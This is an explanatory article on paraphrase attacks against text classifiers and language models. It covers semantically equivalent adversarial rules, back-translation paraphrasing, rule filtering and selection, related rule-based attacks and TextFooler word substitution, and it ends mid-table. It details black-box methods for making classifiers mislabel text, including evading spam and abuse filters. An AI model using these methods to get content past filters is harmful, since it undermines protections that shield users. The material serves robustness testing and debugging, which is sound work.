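# Paraphrase attacks and semantically equivalent adversarial rules: testing text classifiers with edits that keep the meaning

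## What it means to attack a text classifier without changing the meaning

A text classifier is a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text, such as spam or not spam, or positive or negative. It can label a sentence correctly and then mislabel a rewording that any reader would judge the same. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) describe a movie review classifier that labelled "Excellent film" positive but switched to negative when they replaced "film" with "movie". Replacing "movie" with "film" in a reviewer's complaint that the movie "pretty much sucked" changed the label from negative to positive.

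The classifier was a fastText model, a simple and fast design that represents words and pairs of neighbouring words as lists of numbers, uses them to compute a score for each label, and predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the numbers so that the predictions match, as often as possible, the labels people gave to a collection of example texts. It does not force "film" and "movie" to end up with the same numbers. fastText is tiny by the standards of 2026, but the fault persists in far bigger models. In *perturber*, a description of IBM Research software that makes such edits on request, Tran (2026) writes that rewordings and other harmless variants routinely change the answers of large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots.

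### Why a good test score can hide the fault

Developers usually judge a classifier by its held-out accuracy. They train the model on part of the labelled texts and count how often its labels match the human ones on the rest. This is a fair estimate of how the model will do on more texts of the same kind. But both parts normally come from the same collection, so they share any oddities it has.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call such an oddity a systematic gap. One of their examples is SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs on which a model must decide, among other things, whether one sentence follows from the other. In both the training and test data, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where it does. A model that treats "cat" as evidence that the sentence doesn't follow will therefore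 do well on the test, even though the word doesn't determine whether it follows. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, add that a single average score also makes it hard to find where a model fails.

A test set normally holds each review in only one wording. If it contains "Excellent film" and the classifier labels that correctly, the accuracy figure doesn't measure whether the classifier would also get "Excellent movie" right. To find out, someone has to write the second wording and run the classifier on it.

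### The idea came from images, and only part of it carries over

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term for images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. If x is the picture as a list of pixel values, f the classifier and l the wrong label, the search looks for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r is still a legal pixel value. The changes it found were too small for a person to notice. The practice is older than the term. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces adversarial examples against spam filters back to 2004.

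A change too small to see can alter a classifier's output because its effects add up across many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* with a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x. Adding a small change η to the image makes the sum w·x + w·η. If every pixel value moves by the same tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixel values. This increase can be large because n is very large (a colour image 224 pixels square holds 150,528 values). An image stored at 8 bits per pixel discards any difference below 1/255 of its range, and in principle ε can be even smaller than that. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue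 that they behave enough like one for the same method to work.

Invisible changes to a picture also help testers, because two pictures that look identical have the same correct label and nobody has to check the label of the altered one.

Edits to text can't be made arbitrarily small. The smallest possible edit changes one character, and as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, two different strings can always be told apart. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect on the meaning. Changing "The acting is good" to "The acting is not good" adds only four characters, counting the space, but reverses the verdict. Changing "The plot bored me" to "I found the story tedious" replaces nearly every word but keeps the verdict the same. A limit on the number of changed characters would therefore allow the first edit and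 exclude the second.

A change of wording is always visible, but readers may overlook some changes of spelling or encoding, or read past them easily. *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, a 2019 paper on visual attacks, replaces letters with others that look much the same, so that a reader sees a familiar word while the computer receives different codes. *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) points out that people often read words with jumbled inner letters without trouble. It also warns that some character noise stops people from understanding the text, in which case it is unreasonable to expect the model to keep its answer.

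So an attack by rewording needs a condition other than smallness, and the condition is sameness of meaning. A meaning-preserving edit is a change that competent readers judge to leave the meaning of the text the same. A label-changing edit is one after which the correct label is different. An adversarial example is valid if its correct label, as people judge it, is still the original one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin call a paraphrase that keeps the meaning of one input but changes the prediction a semantically equivalent adversary, or SEA. In symbols, with x the original and x′ the paraphrase:

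SEA(x, x′) = 1 if SemEq(x, x′) = 1 and f(x) ≠ f(x′), and 0 otherwise.

SemEq is 1 when the two texts mean the same thing, which is hard to establish. The formula does not need the correct label, because where the label depends only on meaning, a model that gives different predictions for two texts with the same meaning must be wrong about at least one of them. In their experiments, the researchers started only from texts that the model had labelled correctly, so the error was on the paraphrase. A search-and-replace rule that produces SEAs on many inputs, such as "film" → "movie", is called a semantically equivalent adversarial rule, or SEAR.

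### Oversensitivity and overstability

The "Excellent film" case shows oversensitivity, where the prediction changes although the meaning has not. The opposite fault is overstability, where the prediction stays the same despite a change in meaning that changes the correct label. Jia and Liang (2017) drew this distinction in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, when they adapted adversarial examples from images to text. They considered paraphrase the direct counterpart of invisible image noise, but targeted overstability instead because most edits to a sentence change its meaning and reliable paraphrases were hard to generate.

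A review from the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues can test a classifier for overstability. The original says a comedy "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" with its audience, and its correct label is negative. The researchers changed the correct label to positive by editing a few phrases, so that the gags became hilarious and the film now "creates a deep connection", and left much of the rest alone. A classifier that labeled both versions negative would be overstable.

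A tester needs to look for both faults, because the easiest way to remove one is to introduce the other. A classifier that labels every text "positive" has no oversensitivity, since no paraphrase changes its prediction, but it is useless. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) runs separate experiments for the two faults on the same automatic essay-scoring models. CheckList, the testing method introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, similarly separates invariance tests, in which the prediction should stay the same after an edit, from directional tests, in which it should move in a known direction. Both kinds of test compare two predictions, so a developer can run them on unlabelled texts.

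### What the tester can see of the model

Testers searching for damaging edits differ in how much they know about the model. With black-box access, a tester can submit a text and see the output, but cannot see the model's parameters or compute its gradients. A gradient gives how much, and in which direction, the model's error would change if each number in its input changed slightly. A tester with gradients can calculate which parts of the input are most worth changing, while a tester without them has to make an edit, submit the text and see what happens.

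How much a tester can learn from a query depends on what the classifier returns. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence, from decision-based attacks, which get only the label. For example, if an edit lowers the confidence in "positive" from 0.93 to 0.71, the tester knows that it is moving the classifier away from that label and can add a second edit. If the classifier returns only "positive", the same edit appears to have failed. Confidence scores still provide less information than gradients, as Jia and Liang note. A tester without access to the model's internals can partly make up for this by training a substitute model, attacking it with full access, and trying the resulting texts on the real target.

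Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin assume black-box access, which means they use only the classifier's predictions. Their method therefore applies to any classifier that accepts text, including a commercial one that customers can reach only over the internet.

### Three measures

Papers often report three figures that are easy to confuse. The flip rate is the share of previously correct predictions that become wrong when the tester applies a rule or set of rules. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds at least one edit that changes the prediction. Accuracy after attack is the classifier's accuracy once every successful edit has replaced the original text.

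Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 movie reviews correctly. (All numbers in this example are invented.) A developer applies the rule "film" → "movie" wherever it fits. The word "film" occurs in 30 of the 80 correctly labelled reviews, and the swap makes the prediction wrong in 8 of them. The developer then runs a search that tries many edits on each of the 80 reviews and stops at the first edit that changes the label. The search finds such an edit for 32 of the reviews.

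| Measure (invented numbers) | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any edit | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Flip rate of the rule | 8 / 80 | 10% |
| Attack success rate of the search | 32 / 80 | 40% |
| Accuracy after attack | (80 − 32) / 100 | 48% |

The flip rate counts all 80 correct predictions in its denominator, including the 50 for reviews without the word "film". Among the 30 reviews that contain it, the rule flips 8 predictions, or 27%. A rule about a rare word can therefore flip a large share of the predictions on reviews that contain the word and still have a very low flip rate overall.

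Attack success rate and accuracy after attack summarize the same search with different denominators. When the search covers exactly the texts the classifier labelled correctly, accuracy after attack equals accuracy × (1 − attack success rate), here 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. At the same success rate, a classifier that began at 95% would end at 57%. Readers therefore need the starting accuracy to tell whether a low accuracy after attack reflects a fragile classifier or one that was already mediocre.

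The change in average accuracy differs from all of these. Suppose the "film" rule also corrects 5 of the classifier's 20 wrong predictions. Accuracy over all 100 reviews then falls only from 80% to 77%, although 13 predictions have changed. Tran warns that the net change understates instability for this reason, and *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) raises the same objection to average accuracy in tests that add irrelevant text to a question.

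The figures also depend on the edits being valid. If readers decide that 8 of the 32 successful edits changed the correct label, and the search finds no valid replacements for those reviews, the attack success rate falls to 24 / 80, or 30%, and accuracy after attack rises to 56%. Finding no successful edits is weak evidence that the classifier is robust, since the search covers only the edits it tried. Gardner and colleagues make the same point about their own contrast sets and adversarial tests generally, which can show that a model is wrong near a given text but can't confirm that it is right.

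### Who runs such tests

Developers run these attacks to find bugs before their users do. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe their work this way, and they regard image noise as more of a security concern than a bug, because images with such noise appear only when somebody attacks the system. Rewordings, however, are common in ordinary use. A reviewer who writes "movie" isn't trying to fool the classifier, and the developer wants to know how many such reviews it will mislabel. The flip rate of a rule is therefore a natural measure, though it predicts the damage in use only to the extent that the test texts resemble what users write.

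Adversaries want a classifier to mislabel a particular text. A spammer wants the message delivered, and someone posting abuse wants the filter to pass it. Researchers also act as adversaries to test defences. NIST records that a team got past the email protection of the security firm Proofpoint by training a substitute model and using what they learned from it against the real system. An adversary needs only one wording that gets through and that the recipient still understands, not a rule that works on many texts, so the attack success rate is closer to what matters. The wording may not even have to look natural. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who share an illegal copy of a document, knowing that somebody has altered the file but not minding as long as it still says the same thing.

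## Finding adversarial paraphrases and turning them into rules (SEARs)

A developer can look for semantically equivalent adversaries by hand, rewording one text at a time and running each version through the classifier. In 2018 Ribeiro and colleagues automated this. Their program paraphrases texts that a model already handles correctly, scores how well each paraphrase keeps the meaning, and queries the model until a prediction changes. It then turns the successful paraphrases into search-and-replace rules and picks a short list of rules for a person to check.

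They ran it on three tasks. The first was sentiment analysis of movie reviews, in which a model labels each review as positive or negative. The second was visual question answering, in which their model picked one of four answers to a question about a picture. The third was reading comprehension, in which a model answers a question by copying words from a paragraph. For the two question-answering tasks, the program edits only the question.

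### Writing paraphrases by back-translation

The program writes its paraphrases by back-translation: it translates a sentence into another language and then back. "Good movie!" becomes "Bom filme!" in Portuguese and "Bon film!" in French. "Good film!" has the same translations, so translating back into English can produce either sentence. Nie (2019) explains in a reading-group post on the paper that the technique assumes two English sentences with the same translation mean the same thing. That isn't always true, since Portuguese "em", for instance, can translate both "in" and "on".

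Ribeiro and colleagues translated sentences into both Portuguese and French, then used the two translations together to generate English paraphrases. They trained their translation models on 2 million English–Portuguese and 1 million English–French sentence pairs from European Parliament proceedings, news and other sources. For each possible next word, the program takes a weighted sum of the probabilities from the Portuguese-to-English and French-to-English models. It uses beam search, which extends only the most probable unfinished sentences at each step, and produces a ranked list of paraphrases with their probabilities.

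The researchers decided against comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence, because embedding scores don't explicitly penalise unnatural English. A translation model has learned to produce normal sentences, so it gives "Movie good" a low probability even though it contains the right words.

### Scoring how well a paraphrase keeps the meaning

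Write P(x′|x) for the probability that the round trip turns sentence x into x′, and P(x|x) for the probability that it gives back x unchanged. The semantic score of the paraphrase is

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)).

The program divides by P(x|x) because the raw probabilities of paraphrases of different sentences are not comparable. The probabilities of all possible outputs for a sentence add up to 1, so if a sentence has many good paraphrases, each has a low probability. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides with "good movie" and "good".

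| Original | Output of the round trip | Probability | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| good movie | good movie | 0.35 | 1 |
| good movie | good film | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| good movie | great movie | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| good | good | 0.70 | 1 |
| good | great | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| good | excellent | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Swapping "good" for "great" is the same edit in both cases, but "great" has a probability of 0.20 and "great movie" has 0.10. A cutoff of 0.15 on the raw probability would accept the first and reject the second. After the division, both score 0.29. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of methods for explaining language models, note that longer sentences are inherently less probable, so raw probabilities would also penalise length. The min in the formula caps the score at 1 when a paraphrase is more probable than the original.

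The program treats x′ as equivalent to x if S(x, x′) is at least a threshold τ (tau). To set τ, Ribeiro and colleagues generated candidate adversaries and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether each one meant the same as its original. Any value of τ splits the candidates into those scoring above it and those scoring below it. The researchers chose the value that minimised the entropy of the two groups, a measure of how mixed the workers' judgments were within each group. A group's entropy is 0 if the workers judged every candidate in it equivalent, and 1 bit, the maximum, if they judged half of them equivalent. This gave τ = 0.0008.

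This threshold is very permissive, since a paraphrase can be 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence and still pass. In the slides' example, "Movie good" has a probability of 0.001, which gives a score of about 0.003, so it would pass. The score is therefore more useful for ranking paraphrases than for rejecting bad ones. Madsen and colleagues give the threshold as 0.8, which would be far stricter, because "good film" would pass but "great movie" would not. Neither threshold applies to another paraphraser, because the scores depend on the translation models used.

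### Querying the model

The program submits the paraphrases to the model under test, starting with the highest-scoring one. It stops when the prediction changes or when the scores fall below τ. To find rules, it collects more than one adversarial paraphrase per sentence where it can.

In the visual task, the model was shown a picture with a tray and correctly answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" It switched to "green" for four rewordings, listed here from the highest score to the lowest: "What colour is the tray?", "Which color is the tray?", "What color is it?" and "How color is tray?". Ribeiro and colleagues count the first two as equivalent to the original, consider "What color is it?" close enough to be useful, and reject "How color is tray?" as ungrammatical.

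Nie points out that the search is trial and error. The program doesn't use failed paraphrases to choose the next one, and it can find only the faults that its paraphraser triggers.

### Proposing rules

A developer may not have the patience to read a long list of individual adversaries, or may not see what they have in common. The program therefore generalises each adversary into several candidate rules of the form a → c, which replace the first occurrence of a in a text with c.

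When an adversary turns "What color is it?" into "Which color is it?", the program first finds the shortest continuous stretch of words that accounts for the change, which gives the rule What → Which. This rule may be too broad, so the program also proposes versions that include the word before or after the stretch, here What color → Which color. That version is safer but applies only to questions about colour. To get rules of intermediate breadth, the program replaces words with their part-of-speech tags, grammatical labels that a standard tool assigns automatically. Since "color" is a noun, it proposes What NOUN → Which NOUN, which also covers "What resource" and "What health problem". Since "What" is a wh-pronoun (tagged WP), it also proposes WP color → Which color.

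The program does this for every adversary of every sentence. The resulting pool contains many near-duplicate rules and many that damage the sentences they change.

### Filtering out rules that change the meaning

A rule stays in the pool only if at least 90% of the sentences it edits remain equivalent to their originals, according to the semantic score. The rule What → Which fails because it works for "What color is it?" but turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". The rule What NOUN → Which NOUN passes because it requires a noun after "What", so it doesn't change the second question.

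The 90% threshold applies to all the sentences a rule edits, not just the ones whose predictions flip. Suppose a rule edits 100 sentences and changes the meaning of 10, so it just passes the filter. Edits that change the meaning may also be more likely to change the prediction. If all 10 of those sentences flip and only 10 of the other 90 do, half of the rule's flips are not evidence of a fault in the model.

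### Selecting a short list

The remaining pool is still too long to read, so the program selects at most B rules, where B is the number a person is willing to check. It looks for the set R that maximises

Σₓ max over r in R of S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x)),

where r(x) is sentence x after rule r, and SEA is 1 if the edited sentence is a semantically equivalent adversary and 0 if not. Each sentence thus contributes the score of the best adversary that any selected rule makes from it. A second rule that breaks the same sentence adds nothing unless its paraphrase scores higher, which keeps near-duplicates off the list.

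Finding the best possible set is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The program instead uses a greedy method, which starts with the rule that has the highest total and repeatedly adds whichever rule raises the total most. The objective is monotone submodular, meaning that adding a rule never lowers the total, and a rule never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. For such functions, the greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

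In the following invented example, a classifier labels six sentences correctly. Three rules have passed the filter, and each changes the prediction on every sentence it matches. The table gives the semantic score of each successful edit.

| Sentence (invented) | film → movie | is → 's | really → truly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lovely film. | 0.9 | – | – |
| The film is a delight. | 0.9 | 0.8 | – |
| This film is dull. | 0.9 | 0.8 | – |
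| It is really funny. | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The cast is really good. | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| I really liked it. | – | – | 0.7 |
| Total | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

Suppose the developer will check two rules. The greedy method starts with is → 's, which has the highest total, 3.2. Adding film → movie would contribute 0.9 from "A lovely film" and improve two other sentences by 0.1 each, a gain of 1.1. Adding really → truly would gain only 0.7, all from "I really liked it". So the method picks film → movie and ends with a total of 4.3.

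The best pair is film → movie and really → truly. These two rules apply to different sentences and together cover all six, for a total of 4.8. The greedy method missed this pair because it chose is → 's first, but it still reached 90% of the best total, well above the guaranteed 63%.

### How often the rules broke the models of 2016 and 2017

The three models were good examples of their time. fastText and the visual question-answering system date from 2016, and BiDAF, the reading comprehension model, from 2017. Ribeiro and colleagues trained fastText on reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes and tested it on sentences from IMDB, another movie site, to imitate a developer who trains a model on public data and then applies it to slightly different data. The model labelled about 78% of the test sentences correctly. The visual system chose the right answer out of four about 56% of the time.

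The table shows each rule's flip rate and an example of a prediction it flips. In the rules, DET stands for a determiner such as "the", ADV for an adverb such as "where", and VBZ for a verb form such as "is" or "has".

| Model | Rule | Flip rate | Original text | Prediction before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | is → was | 4% | Ray Charles is legendary. | positive → negative |
| fastText | movie → film | 2% | This is not movie making. | negative → positive |
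| fastText | film → movie | 1% | I'll give this film 10 out of 10! | positive → negative |
| fastText | this → that | 1% | Now this is a movie I really dislike. | negative → positive |
| fastText | DET NOUN is → it is | 1% | The dialog is atrocious. | negative → positive |
| Visual system | What NOUN → Which NOUN | 3.9% | What color is the jet? | gray → white |
| Visual system | WP VBZ → WP's | 3.3% | Who is holding the baby? | woman → man |
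| Visual system | color → colour | 2.2% | What color is the tray? | pink → green |
| Visual system | ADV is → ADV's | 2.1% | Where is the jet? | sky → airport |
| BiDAF | ? → ?? | 3% | How long is the Rhine? | 1,230 km → more than 1,050,000 |
| BiDAF | What VBZ → What's | 2% | What is the NASUWT? | trade unions → teachers in Wales |
| BiDAF | What NOUN → Which NOUN | 1% | What resource was mined in the Newcastle area? | coal → wool |

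When a second question mark was added to a question about the length of the Rhine, BiDAF answered with the population of Cologne. This rule made 202 correct answers wrong. Each rate in the table is small, but the four rules for the visual system together flipped more than 10% of its predictions. The two question-answering systems also shared some weaknesses, such as contractions and "Which" questions, although one uses paragraphs and the other uses pictures.

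These rates may be somewhat too high for new texts, because the program selected rules that caused many flips on the validation data and the researchers measured the rates on the same data. A rule that succeeded partly by chance would do worse on new sentences. This matters little for a rule with 202 flips and more for a rule with only a few. A tester can avoid the problem by selecting rules on one half of the data and measuring flip rates on the other.

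Fixed rules still affect much newer models. *TokDrift* (2025) applied a set of rewrite rules to program code and tested nine language models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten code. Averaged over the models, the effect of a rule on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.9 percentage points to a gain of 0.3. These net changes can hide many changed answers. When Tran swapped easily confused words such as "their" and "there" in multiple-choice questions, every model's accuracy stayed almost the same, but around fifty of its answers changed.

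### Which rules people accepted

Because the semantic score is sometimes wrong, people review the rules in the last step. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students, graduates and professors who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. Each saw 20 rules per task, one at a time, and accepted only those that kept the meaning. Whenever someone rejected a rule, the program recomputed the rest of the list, since a previously redundant rule might now be worth showing.

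On average they accepted 17.32 of the 20 sentiment rules but only 8.69 of the 20 rules for visual questions. More than half of the visual rules failed a human check after passing a filter that was supposed to guarantee 90% equivalence. Checking each set of 20 took an average of 5.4 minutes for sentiment and 10.1 minutes for visual questions, or about 16 and 30 seconds per rule. The researchers attributed the difference in time to the sentiment rules containing fewer part-of-speech tags. An abstract rule such as VERB on → VERB is harder to judge than movie → film because the checker has to imagine everything it might match.

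The accepted rules, at most ten per person, flipped 14.2% of correct predictions on visual questions and 10.9% on sentiment, several times as many as the same people flipped with rules they wrote themselves.

The rejected rules that the paper lists fall into two groups. Some change or drop prepositions. The rule on → in works for "What is on the background?", but it turns "What is on?", asked about lights or a television, into "What is in?". VERB on → VERB drops the preposition and produces "What are the planes parked?". Back-translation through Portuguese may partly explain these errors, because "em" means both "in" and "on". The other group breaks the grammar. VBP → is, where VBP stands for a verb form such as "are", produces "Where is the water bottles". Ribeiro and colleagues say that their scorer penalises preposition changes too little and favours common words.

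### Whether the accepted rules keep the meaning

The rule with the highest flip rate on sentiment, is → was, changes the tense and therefore the meaning. Changing "Ray Charles is legendary" to "Ray Charles was legendary" may suggest that he no longer is. Yet at least 20 of the 26 experts accepted the rule. They also accepted DET NOUN is → it is, which turns "The dialog is atrocious" into "It is atrocious" and extends a complaint about the dialogue to the whole film.

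The most likely explanation is that the experts were judging whether the verdict on the film stayed the same. Nie reports that the reading group raised a similar objection, that two sentences can have the same effect in a particular task without being synonymous. In the terms used here, an edit like changing "is" to "was" is valid for sentiment because the correct label doesn't change, but it does not strictly preserve meaning.

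The change of tense hardly matters when debugging a sentiment classifier. The model ought to label the praise of Ray Charles positive in either tense, so the flip is a real error. But a classifier that sorts news reports into current and past events should change its label when "is" becomes "was", and a tester who reused the rule there would count correct behaviour as a fault. People's acceptance of a rule therefore holds only for the task on which they judged it.

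### What a flip rate leaves out

A flip rate also counts texts that the rule doesn't change, so very different rules can have similar rates. Nie raises this point about color → colour. If only 2.2% of the questions contained "color", a flip rate of 2.2% would mean that the rule changed the model's prediction every time it applied. The rule ? → ?? applies to practically every question, so its 3% flip rate means that it leaves about 97 in 100 predictions unchanged. The two rules look about equally harmful in the table, but the first may reveal a consistent failure on British spelling, while the second may reveal a slight instability on nearly all questions.

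A tester should therefore report the number of matches alongside the number of flips. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) makes a related distinction for single-word edits, with one measure of how well a classifier withstands them and another of a particular word's power to change predictions.

### Which rewordings the method cannot find

The method works only on single sentences, because the paraphrase models of 2018 were inaccurate on longer texts. Most movie reviews have several sentences, so a developer would have to test them one sentence at a time or apply rules found on short texts to long ones.

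Its adversarial paraphrases also stay close to the original, differing by an average of 6.2 characters for visual questions and 9.0 for sentiment. Translation tends to keep the word order of a sentence, so the program rarely produces rewrites like one person's change of "Also great directing and photography" to "Photography and directing were on point".

A better paraphraser would solve only part of this problem, since the rule format has the same bias. If a paraphrase turns an active sentence into a passive one, the shortest stretch of text covering the change is nearly the whole sentence, and a rule made from it would match almost no other sentences. Search-and-replace rules are better suited to finding faults triggered by a word or short phrase. A classifier that is oversensitive to word order could pass a SEAR test with few changed predictions.

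### Later methods that use rules

Few researchers have pursued this approach. Madsen and colleagues (2021) found little work on rules that explain a model's behaviour, which they attributed to such rules being difficult to produce. Three attacks on text classifiers from 2019 and 2020 closely resemble SEARs, but all of them check less thoroughly whether the meaning is preserved.

Li, Vargas and Sakurai (2019), in *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification*, build rules out of misspellings. One component might look for a word containing "i" and "l" and insert an "a" after them, which turns "film" into "filam". Others swap or delete letters. A component used alone fooled the classifier at most 3% of the time, mostly because it found nothing to match, so a rule combines ten or more components and makes up to five changes per text. An evolutionary search, which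 repeatedly replaces the weakest components with random new ones, reached a misclassification rate of 38.67% on a sentiment classifier, compared with 9.29% for a random search. The classifier was a convolutional network, a common design before 2018. These rules test tolerance of typing errors. A spelling checker in front of the model might remove many of the edits, but it would not undo a swap between correctly spelled words such as "movie" and "film".

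In *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020), Singh, Joshi and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo use gradients to find adjectives that change a convolutional network's predictions on Amazon electronics reviews. To try to preserve the meaning, they require the new adjective to have the same polarity as the old one, a similar embedding, and to be plausible in that position according to the language model BERT. They then generalise the successful swaps into rules, which they apply to other classifiers without using gradients. The resulting rules include good → fantastic before a noun, and first → second. "First" and "second" pass all three checks but don't mean the same thing. Unlike SEARs, this method has no filter that tests a rule on all the sentences it matches.

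In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) look for rules that work on a classifier they have never queried. They start with six of their own models. For every word in the training texts, they try each synonym from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning, and record how much the swap lowers the models' combined score for the correct label and raises the scores for the others. A rule's priority is its average effect over all texts. Each rule also belongs to a label, so brilliant → brainy is for positive reviews and excellent → splendid is for negative ones. To attack a text, the program applies the rules with the highest priority, changing up to 30% of the words.

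Across 63 models, these rules fooled the classifier on 69.0% of news articles and 87.7% of movie reviews. A search attack that sent the target about 176 queries per news article had nearly the same success rate on news, 69.1%. BERT and two related models were fooled less often, on 33.0% of news articles and 58.3% of reviews. These figures aren't comparable with the 1% to 4% for single SEARs, because a SEAR replaces one word or phrase per text, while these attacks may replace nearly a third of the words.

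The edits often change the meaning. In one article that fooled all 63 models, "Nortel Networks Corp." had become "Nortel Web Corp.", and in another, "President Bush" had become "Chairman Bush". A reader could still tell that the Nortel story is about business, so its label is still correct. But the edit changes the meaning, as changing "is" to "was" does, and it also makes the sentence false.

### Rebuilding the method in 2026

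Ribeiro and colleagues published their code, but it is hard to run today. The installation instructions for *sears* specify 2017 releases of the machine learning library PyTorch (0.2.0, built for Python 3.5), TensorFlow (1.3.0) and the part-of-speech tagger spaCy (1.9.0). The user also has to install the researchers' own copy of a translation toolkit and download the translation models separately.

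A tester would first replace the paraphraser, most simply with a large language model prompted for rewordings. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) gives prompts that request ten rewrites of a text that keep its meaning but change it at a chosen level, such as single words or sentence structure. The single-word prompt also allows misspellings and the deletion of small words, so a tester who wants only paraphrases would need to remove that part. Tran's *perturber* offers similar rewrites ready-made, including round-trip translation through a language the user chooses. According to Tran, a more distant language produces paraphrases that differ more from the original. Rewrites that change sentence structure would remove one limit of the 2018 paraphraser, but not the limit of the rule format.

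The semantic score can't be computed if a language model reached over the internet returns paraphrases without the probabilities P(x′|x) and P(x|x). With an open model on their own machine, testers can compute both, but the threshold of 0.0008 would be meaningless, and they would have to collect new human judgements to set another. Alternatively, they can ask a second language model whether two texts mean the same, as Tran does, and use its answers in the filter. The selection step could then count every accepted adversary as 1.

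Proposing, filtering and selecting rules needs little more than a current part-of-speech tagger and ordinary code. Only the number of queries grows, and with 1,000 sentences and 20 paraphrases each, the search takes up to 20,000 queries before the program tests any rule on other sentences. This is trivial for a small classifier, but a tester using a commercial service that charges by the query may want to start with fewer sentences.

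A developer can also skip the discovery of rules and start from a fixed list. *perturber* has 68 edits, including American to British spelling and "do not" to "don't", so a developer can try edits similar to two of the 2018 findings without any search. A fixed list can't reveal a weakness that nobody thought to include, and it still needs the filter. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) uses hand-written rules that replace a word with a WordNet synonym based on its part of speech. Its example for verbs turns "Who won the game?" into "Who prevailed the game?". A person spots this error at once, and at the pace of the 2018 experts, checking a list of 20 rules takes about ten minutes.

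## Generating edits by word substitution and by rewriting sentences

To measure how many correct predictions some rewording could overturn, a tester needs a generator that searches each text separately for an edit that makes the classifier wrong. SEARs alone are not enough for this. Such generators replace single words, rewrite the whole sentence to a chosen structure, or use a paraphraser trained against the classifier.

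### Replacing words one at a time

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, a word-substitution attack that later researchers often use as a baseline. The attack needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its gradients.

The program first ranks the words by their effect on the prediction. It deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text and records how far the confidence falls:

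I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w),

where X is the text, Y its correct label and F_Y the classifier's confidence in that label. If the deletion changes the prediction, the program adds the rise in confidence in the new label. It then sets aside stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

TextFooler starts with the most important word and looks up as many as 50 near neighbours in a set of word embeddings. Ordinary embeddings place words that occur in similar contexts close together, so "good" may lie near "bad". TextFooler therefore uses embeddings adjusted for finding synonyms, and accepts only neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (the maximum is 1). It drops candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word, and those that lower the whole sentence's similarity to the original too much,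 as measured by a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder.

The program then tries the remaining candidates on the classifier. If any of them changes the prediction, the program picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

In this example with invented numbers, an imaginary classifier labels the review "A gripping story with superb acting" positive with a confidence of 0.92. Deleting "superb" lowers the confidence to 0.55, so the word's importance is the difference, 0.37. The importance of "gripping" is 0.14, of "acting" 0.04 and of "story" 0.01. The program skips "a" and "with" and tries the other words in order of importance, starting with "superb" and then "gripping". The minimum sentence similarity is 0.80.

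| Replacement (invented numbers) | Sentence similarity | Confidence in "positive" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb → brilliantly | – | – | Wrong part of speech |
| superb → imposing | 0.76 | – | Similarity too low |
| superb → splendid | 0.95 | 0.81 | Passes, but lowers the confidence less |
| superb → terrific | 0.93 | 0.63 | Kept |
| gripping → exciting | 0.94 | 0.56 | Prediction unchanged |
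| gripping → riveting | 0.92 | 0.47 | Prediction changes; kept |
| gripping → chilling | 0.84 | 0.31 | Prediction changes, but less similar |

The result is "A riveting story with terrific acting", which the classifier labels negative. The search took 12 queries: one for the original, six for the deletions and five for the candidates that passed both filters. "Chilling" lowered the confidence further than "riveting", but the program chose "riveting" because it ranks candidates that change the prediction only by similarity. If "chilling" had been the only successful candidate, the program would have accepted it.

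The search is greedy, so it never revisits an earlier choice. Once "riveting" has changed the prediction, the program doesn't check whether it could put "superb" back, so some of its edits may be unnecessary.

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, a model already trained on general text, after training it further (fine-tuning it) on labelled examples for each task. They tested the attack on 1,000 texts from each collection.

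| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before → after attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
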